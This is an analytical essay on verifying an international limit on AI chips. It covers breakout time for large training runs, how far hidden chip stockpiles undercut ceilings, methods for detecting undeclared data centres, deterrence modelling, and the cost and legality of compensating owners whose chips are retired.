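Breakout time is how long a party would need to complete what an agreement forbids after deciding to break it. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. When Iran and six world powers reached a nuclear agreement in July 2015, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The agreement aimed to lengthen it to about a year for at least a decade, so other governments could respond before Iran had the material.

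To get there, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its programme again, and by 2024 American officials estimated the breakout time at a week or two.

The one-year figure covered only the time needed to produce the uranium, and building a bomb would have taken longer. It also assumed that Iran would use sites inspectors knew about. Analysts call the use of secret sites "sneak-out". A country or company could likewise break a limit on AI chips at either known or secret sites.

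### The formula

For AI, the forbidden activity might be a training run above an agreed size. The time to complete one is:

*breakout time = assembly time + operations needed ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)*

A training run the size of Grok 4's requires 5×10^26 FLOP. If H100s achieve 40% of their rated 989 trillion FLOP/s (earlier examples used a more optimistic 50%), 100,000 of them perform about 4×10^19 operations per second and finish the run in 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days. With 10,000 H100s, the same run takes about four years.

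Assembly time depends on whether the chips are already installed. Chips serving customers in a large data centre could switch to training within days. Chips in boxes need a building, power, cooling and network cables. xAI said in 2024 that it had set up 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. At that pace, 100,000 boxed chips would have a breakout time of 122 + 146 = 268 days.

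The table leaves out assembly time and varies the other two quantities.

| Operations needed | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 146 days | 15 days |
| 5×10^27 FLOP | 400 years | 40 years | 4 years | 146 days |

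The times in the million-chip column are probably too short, because it is hard to keep that many chips busy on one job. All the times also leave out the smaller experiments developers do before a big run. If those took as much computing as the run itself, the times would double.

The size of Grok 4's training run is only a reference point. xAI has already completed that run, and nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model. If the danger came from running many copies of an existing model, no training would be necessary, and the breakout time would be little more than the time needed to load the model onto the chips.

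### Lawful chips and hidden chips

A party that breaks a stockpile limit could expel the inspectors, then seize and redirect the chips it was allowed to hold. It could also use any chips it never declared.

The formula also gives the ceiling on the lawful reserve that would provide a year's warning. For a run the size of Grok 4's, that ceiling is about 40,000 H100-equivalents if assembly takes no time, or about 60,000 if it takes 122 days. The five largest American owners held more than 350 times the lower figure at the end of 2025. Iran, by comparison, had to make its breakout time four to six times longer and kept about a third of its centrifuges. Governments might find a ceiling of 4 million easier to accept, but it would give a year's warning only of a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

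Hidden chips matter more under a lower ceiling, and the formula shows how much more. Suppose two parties have the same ceiling, and one also hides 50,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long each would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's, again excluding assembly time.

| Ceiling | Party that obeys | Party that hides 50,000 | Extra capacity from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.9 days | 2.9 days | 1% |
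| 500,000 | 29 days | 27 days | 10% |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 98 days | 50% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 209 days | 250% |
| 0 | Never | 293 days | All the capacity there is |

The hidden chips save the cheating party about 40 minutes under a ceiling of 5 million chips and 17 months under a ceiling of 20,000. Lowering the ceiling from 100,000 to 20,000 adds 19 months to the honest party's breakout time but less than four to the cheating party's. The cheating party never needs more than 293 days, however low the ceiling, because its hidden chips alone can complete the run in that time.

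A party that redirects lawful chips alerts everyone as soon as it turns the inspectors away, but if it uses only hidden chips, other governments might not learn of the run until it is nearly over or finished.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most direct attempt to estimate how many chips a country could hide. Their July 2026 paper divides enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They sort the policies in their eight sources by task, then ask at what facility size each task becomes impractical.

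They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable at small sizes, because inspectors can monitor each chip and only a few factories make them. Finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first, but the eight sources pay more attention to monitoring known facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what searchers could find by comparing the cooling equipment and power use of data centres with those of ordinary buildings. The counts in the last column come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and include data centres of every kind.

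| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Signs visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of many other businesses | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Researchers conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

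That threshold rests on a single study of satellite images, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Clymer's program recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but there were only four smaller ones, and the largest used 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might recognise some in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

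If a state is hiding its chips, they cannot rule out a single site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though this range is very uncertain and they think the upper end would be difficult. By the formula, a site with 10,000 would need four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a site with 100,000 would need 146 days. Either site would need three days or less for a 10^24 FLOP run, which Scher and colleagues would ban.

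Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to leave about a million H100-equivalents untraced, and they also use that figure as a rough upper bound for the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 15 days. The bound depends on that expectation and describes the stock at the end of 2025. If the same 5% were missing from a stock of 49 million, the bound would be about 2.5 million.

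### Searching for buildings, chips or people

Scher and Thiergart are less confident that searching for buildings would work. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, and that twenty such sites might share a training run that would otherwise need 100,000 chips in one place. They suggest that a government might accept 30% higher costs to split the work. If that meant 30% more computing, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 190 days instead of 146. The size of the largest site a country could hide is therefore a poor estimate of how many chips it could hide in total.

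They would rather track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and a register that starts there wouldn't depend on identifying data centres from overhead images. Inspectors also wouldn't have to visit hundreds of data centres that contain no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks. This approach works best for new chips.

Baker and colleagues rely more on people. Their main methods for finding undeclared clusters include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and financial audits as supplements, because each is too limited or too easy for a determined state to defeat. Governments could start using the main methods soon, but Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear, since a state could confine a secret project to a small group it trusts and watches.

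Nuclear history gives some support to this approach. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's secret underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, two years before it began enriching uranium. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to search for secret data centres too, and to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes.

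Undeclared chips could also be at declared sites, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that inspectors count chips, install cameras, and check what leaves the building.

These methods work best together. Satellites can direct inspectors to the largest sites, and factory records can show roughly how many chips are missing. But finding tens of thousands of chips that a state is trying to hide would depend heavily on human sources, and no public evidence shows how often those would succeed.

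### Assumptions behind the estimates

Several assumptions affect these times more than the choice of chip does:

- **Operations needed.** Between the top and bottom rows of the first table, the requirement grows 5,000-fold. At a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, 146 days would become 49 after one year, and the ceiling for a year's warning would fall from 40,000 to about 13,000. A party could also continue training an existing model, much as partly enriched uranium would have given Iran a head start.
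- **Secrecy.** A small reserve is harder to find, but it has to stay hidden for longer. If searchers had a 5% chance of finding a project each month, one with 100,000 chips would have a 78% chance of finishing a run the size of Grok 4's undetected. One with 10,000 chips would have only a 9% chance, because it would need four years. Its monthly risk would probably be lower than 5%, which would narrow the gap.
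- **Staff.** Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Each of them could reveal a secret project. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project will need fewer people.
- **Power.** By Scher and Thiergart's comparison, 100,000 H100s use about as much electricity as 110,000 American homes. Newer chips need much less for the same work.

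The remaining assumption is that other governments would respond in time.

### The time left to respond

A long breakout time helps only if other governments can discover the violation and act before it succeeds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this problem for a pause in frontier AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases several of his figures on work by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

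In the model, one country is six months behind the other when both pause AI development. If the trailing country secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After a year of pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because computing capacity in the model keeps doubling every six months while the AI systems stay the same. An inspection system that took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

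By the same reasoning, a ceiling that held computing capacity constant would keep this window from shrinking, at least until better algorithms shortened it. Baker and colleagues mention rules on making and acquiring AI hardware as a costly way to keep verification workable for longer. They doubt that any agreement could prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely, so they think its role is to give societies time to prepare defences.

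China might demand equal ceilings, which give less encouraging results in the model. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive:

*monitoring needed = temptation to cheat ÷ response window*

In his main example, the temptation is 0.383, which depends on how much a country would gain from cheating compared with cooperating. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs monitoring that would discover a violation at an average rate of 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 times a month. Neither country is willing to pay for a rate above 0.056. The required rate rises as the window shrinks, and it passes that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never start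 if monitoring cost twice as much.

Gan chose the countries' gains and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. His more useful result is that deterrence requires little monitoring. In his example, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country would pay for. If a single successful breakout could be catastrophic, much more is needed than this level of deterrence.

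### Whether to destroy chips or monitor them

Scher and colleagues decided against scrapping chips and factories, although they think doing so might give a decade or more of warning. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

Destroying both the chips and the factories lengthens the assembly time in the formula from days to years. Destroying only the chips lengthens it much less, because at 30 million H100-equivalents a year, the world's factories could replace 100,000 in little more than a day. However, a country without its own factories would first have to find a seller.

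The case for destroying chips is that monitoring can stop overnight. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutting down a whole facility as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to all its chips from one place. That would work against a company whose government supported the agreement, but not against a government that had expelled the inspectors, because that government would control the power. Sealed storage would help somewhat, because a government that broke the seals would still have to reinstall the chips, but xAI's experience suggests that this would take only months.

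Hidden chips are the main argument against destroying all declared chips. If every party did so, a state that had hidden 50,000 would have the world's only AI computing power. The others could not resume development in response, and in Gan's model the threat to resume deters cheating. Keeping some declared chips therefore allows the other parties to respond to a secret breakout, although it also makes an open breakout faster.

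The more dangerous a race would be, the less credible that threat is. Gan tests a version of the model in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than resume, so its threat is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Scher and colleagues fear that a race could end in human extinction, so the threat would not reassure them much. Their draft instead relies on diplomacy and sanctions and, if those fail, on disrupting the forbidden project by other means.

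No single ceiling can both keep the advantage from hidden chips small and give a long warning of a breakout. If a party might be hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents, the ceiling has to be at least 1 million to limit its advantage to 10%, but at that level it could openly complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 15 days. A year's warning requires a ceiling of about 40,000, which would leave the cheating party with three and a half times as many chips as the honest one. The parties could start with a high ceiling and lower it as searches reduced the plausible size of a hidden reserve. Until then, they would depend on inspectors to prevent misuse of the permitted chips.

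## What it would cost to retire chips, and who has paid in comparable cases

Governments that order companies to give up excess chips must decide how much to pay for them, if anything. One starting point is the 2025 price of 16 H100s, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion.

### The price of a million H100s

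Prices a year later were in the same range but varied a lot with where and how the buyer bought. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) cites guides that put a new H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 and a server with eight of them at $250,000 to $320,000. For used chips, IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) relays ranges from the marketplace Compute Exchange, which bases them on sellers' quotes, not completed sales. SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* lists an H100 server near Shanghai at 3.21 million yuan, or about $480,000.

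| Price used | Per H100 | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Scher draft, 2025 | $31,250 | $31 billion |
| New chip, August 2026 | $25,000–31,000 | $25–31 billion |
| New eight-chip server, August 2026 | $31,000–40,000 | $31–40 billion |
| Used chip, server version | $22,000–27,000 | $22–27 billion |
| Used chip, plug-in card | $16,000–20,000 | $16–20 billion |
| Eight-chip server near Shanghai | about $60,000 | $60 billion |

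The plug-in card is cheaper than the server version but only about three-quarters as fast, so retiring a million H100-equivalents would take 1.3 million of these cards and cost $21–26 billion.

At the Scher draft's price, retiring the 2.4 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example of a 40% cut would cost $75 billion. Keeping the world's stock from growing for a year would mean buying out 29 million, as calculated earlier, at a cost of about $900 billion. Compensation on that scale is hard to imagine, which is another reason to control supply first.

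### Costs that the chip price leaves out

A company that loses its chips still has the data centres that housed them. Data centres for a million H100s cost about $14 billion, assuming a typical construction cost of around $10 million per megawatt and Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Owners could put ordinary servers in some of them, but few other customers need so much power in one place. Many owners have also signed long contracts for electricity that they would have to pay for even if they didn't use it.

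Lost revenue is larger. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that transaction rate for mid-October, along with a median advertised rate of $3.53. At $2.74, an H100 rented all year brings in $24,000 before costs. A government that pays full market price for a chip shouldn't also pay for lost revenue, because buyers already factor future rent into that price.

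Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that loans typically cover 70% to 80% of the value of AI chips. They expect total AI debt, including loans for data centres, to pass $7 trillion by 2029. Most lenders want the loan backed by a five-year rental contract with a large cloud company. If a treaty required the chips to be destroyed, lenders would lose both the collateral and the rent that repays the loans. They would presumably insist on being paid first from any compensation.

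### What a three-year-old chip is worth

The table values a hypothetical H100, bought by a company for $30,000 three years ago, on four bases: purchase price, book value, market price and expected earnings. The earnings rows assume that the chip has three years of work left and is always rented, that running it costs $8,000 a year, and that money received a year later is worth 10% less. These assumptions are illustrative, but the rows use actual rental prices.

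| Basis | Value |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 |
| Book value, six-year life | $15,000 |
| Book value, three-year life | $0 |
| Used price, third quarter of 2026 | $22,000–27,000 |
| Expected earnings, rent steady at $2.74 an hour | $39,800 |
| Expected earnings, rent falling 30% a year from $2.74 | $24,600 |
| Expected earnings, rent steady at $1.70 an hour | $17,100 |

The last row uses the October 2025 price of one-year contracts, as reported in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A government that had agreed that month to pay compensation based on expected earnings could have paid less than half of what the same method would have cost a year later. The price of used chips is close to the figure in the row that assumes falling rents, so buyers may not expect the shortage to last.

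Book value is the easiest basis to administer, because companies already report it, but owners that depreciate their chips faster would receive less for the same chip. Book value would also have been far too low for most owners in 2026. Every chip model that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than six-year depreciation would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Refunding the purchase price can fall short too. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports an estimate that B200s were worth 158% of their launch price in September, so an owner refunded the launch price would lose more than a third of the chip's value.

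The market price just before a limit is announced seems the fairest basis for compensation, because it excludes any increase caused by the limit itself. But that price is reliable only if the market is large enough. Compute Exchange opened its marketplace for used chips only in July 2026, and the largest requests it had received were for tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Prices also differ between countries. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* cites a Financial Times report that a B300 system selling for about $600,000 internationally cost 18.5 million yuan in China, more than four times as much. If a treaty used local prices, Chinese owners would be paid far more per chip, partly because of American export controls.

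A neutral reference price would help. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division publishes benchmark prices for oil and gas, has announced daily assessments of American rental prices for four Nvidia chip models. A treaty body could convert those rents into chip values, but the parties would first have to agree on how quickly rents will fall. TPUs would still lack a good reference price, since Google has kept most of them for itself.

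### When the law requires payment

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the clause to a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop so that the rest would sell for more. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that the court treated this as a taking, just as if the government had occupied land.

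*Horne* applies well to chips because a limit would also raise the value of the chips that owners keep. If a 40% cut raised rents by two-thirds, an owner would earn as much from its remaining chips as it had from all of them. Three of the four dissenting justices agreed there had been a taking but wanted to reduce the growers' compensation by what they gained from higher prices. The majority refused, so the government would probably owe the full market value of any chips it seized.

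When the government only restricts how owners use their property, American courts weigh the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. In 1979, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned. Courts would probably treat an order to switch chips off, or to run only approved models on them, similarly. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website leaves large data centres in private hands under monitoring, so that arrangement might cost the US government little in compensation.

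Compulsory destruction is harder to classify. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, without paying them for the trees. In 2018 the government told owners of bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in without payment, and a federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule for other reasons. A government could argue that excess chips are also a public danger, but it would have to explain why a company's first 3 million chips are acceptable and the next 2 million are not.

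Foreign owners may also be able to seek compensation under investment treaties, many of which let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration and claim the market value of an expropriated investment. Tribunals often accept uncompensated regulation if it is fair and serves the public, but the threat of a claim can be expensive. After Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, the Swedish company Vattenfall brought such a case and also sued in German courts. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. A chip treaty could state that complying with it does not count as expropriation, but it could not remove rights that investors from countries outside the treaty hold under separate agreements.

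China's constitution also promises compensation when the state expropriates private property in the public interest, and its civil code calls for fair and reasonable payment. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for providing too little compensation, so a company would have much less leverage than an American one. If the owner is a state company, compensation mostly moves money from one part of the state to another.

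### Four programmes that paid

The United States began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991 to help the former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. It spent roughly $8 billion in the first two decades and helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 land-based missiles. It mostly supplied equipment and contractors, and it paid for the dismantling but did not compensate the states for the value of the weapons. This arrangement failed when Russia had a better use for the material. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a Russian plant to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches.

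Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Russia had earned about $17 billion by the time deliveries ended in 2013. Electricity customers ultimately paid most of this because the fuel was useful. Nobody has found a comparable way to turn an AI chip into something valuable that cannot run AI.

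Australia banned many rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. The government bought about 640,000 guns at listed prices for roughly A$320 million and paid for them with a temporary income-tax surcharge. Gun deaths fell, though researchers disagree about how much of the fall the buyback caused. Australians have since bought other kinds of guns, and the country now has more guns than before the ban.

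From 2020 to 2023, Germany held auctions to pay owners for closing coal plants. Owners named the payment they would accept, and the government accepted the lowest bids first, after adjusting for the emissions each closure would save. The first auction closed 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, about €66,000 per megawatt. The winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant, which had opened only in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion but was losing money. Germany capped the bids, lowered the cap over time and threatened to close the remaining plants later without payment. When gas became scarce in 2022, it let some plants back into the market.

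A million H100s at the Scher draft's price would cost more than all four programmes combined, before adjusting for inflation. A megawatt of H100s is worth about $22 million, nearly 300 times what Germany paid per megawatt in that first auction. Most owners in these cases gave up things they no longer needed or that earned little. Australia forced people to give up guns they wanted, but it paid about A$500 for each.

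### Where the money could come from

In the earlier examples, the larger holder has 5 million H100-equivalents and the smaller has 1 million. A 40% cut would retire 2 million of the larger holder's and 400,000 of the smaller's. At $25,000 each, close to the used price, the total cost would be $60 billion.

If each state paid its own companies, the larger holder's government would owe $50 billion and the smaller one's $10 billion. This would be the simplest arrangement, and no government would have to send money to a rival. A state might still overpay its companies as a hidden subsidy.

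If the governments split a common fund equally, each would contribute $30 billion, so the country with fewer chips would pay $20 billion towards retiring its rival's. China would be very unlikely to accept this. A fund for poorer countries is more plausible. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps developing countries comply.

Under an equal percentage cut, a levy on remaining chips would have no net effect, because each holder would pay as much in levy as it received in compensation. The two holders keep 3.6 million chips, so the levy has to be about $16,700 per chip. The larger holder pays $50 billion on its 3 million and receives $50 billion in compensation. The levy moves money between holders only if the cuts are unequal. Under a single ceiling of 1.8 million, the larger holder would receive $80 billion for retiring 3.2 million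 chips, and the smaller one would pay nearly $29 billion of that while retiring none.

Auctions could reduce the cost of retiring chips by buying from the owners who value them least. Suppose three owners have a million chips each, which they value at $15,000, $25,000 and $40,000 per chip. A government that needs to retire a million chips could pay the first owner $15 billion, or a little more if it guessed that its rivals would bid higher. Taking a third of each owner's chips and paying their full value would cost almost $27 billion. But five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so they might all bid high. Auctions also work better for a national limit than for limits on each company, because the company willing to sell for the least may not be the one over its limit.

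### Would payment encourage companies to buy more?

Promising to pay for retired chips would probably encourage hoarding. In the earlier calculation for a 40% cut, buying early was justified only if the chance of a limit was at least 80%. Refunding the purchase price lowered that threshold to 44%.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the argument that falling chip prices would make it unprofitable to hoard chips for a payout at market price, though that was a reasonable expectation until late 2025. Tom's Hardware reports in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that a batch of H100s was rented again at 95% of the original price when its contract ended. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price on China's black market, to as much as $82,000.

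Prices can still fall. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported rental rate cuts of up to 35% in late November. A government that wants to guarantee that it pays less for older chips could set a fixed schedule, such as the purchase price minus a sixth of that price for each year of age, though American courts might require more for seized chips.

Refusing to pay for chips bought after a past date is a better answer, but it may also violate the Takings Clause, because someone who buys a chip late still owns it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make growers give up some of their raisins without payment as a condition of selling the rest. The court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, whose makers must accept conditions in return for a licence to sell.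 A government might defend a similar licence for AI chips. The cut-off would be legally safer if the limit restricted how chips are used, because courts would then consider what a late buyer could reasonably expect.

Retiring the newest chips could cost much more than any of the estimates above. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. At that price, a million H100-equivalents, or about 440,000 B200s, would bring in almost $37 billion a year before costs. That is more than the whole $31 billion estimate, and a 35% fall in rents would still leave $24 billion a year.

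Governments could give owners advance notice in place of some of the compensation. If rents held steady, two years' notice would reduce the three-year-old H100's expected earnings after the deadline from $39,800 to about $14,500, because the owner would collect the first two years' rent. But the chips would keep running during those two years, which would defeat the purpose if the limit was meant to stop someone from training a dangerous model in that time.
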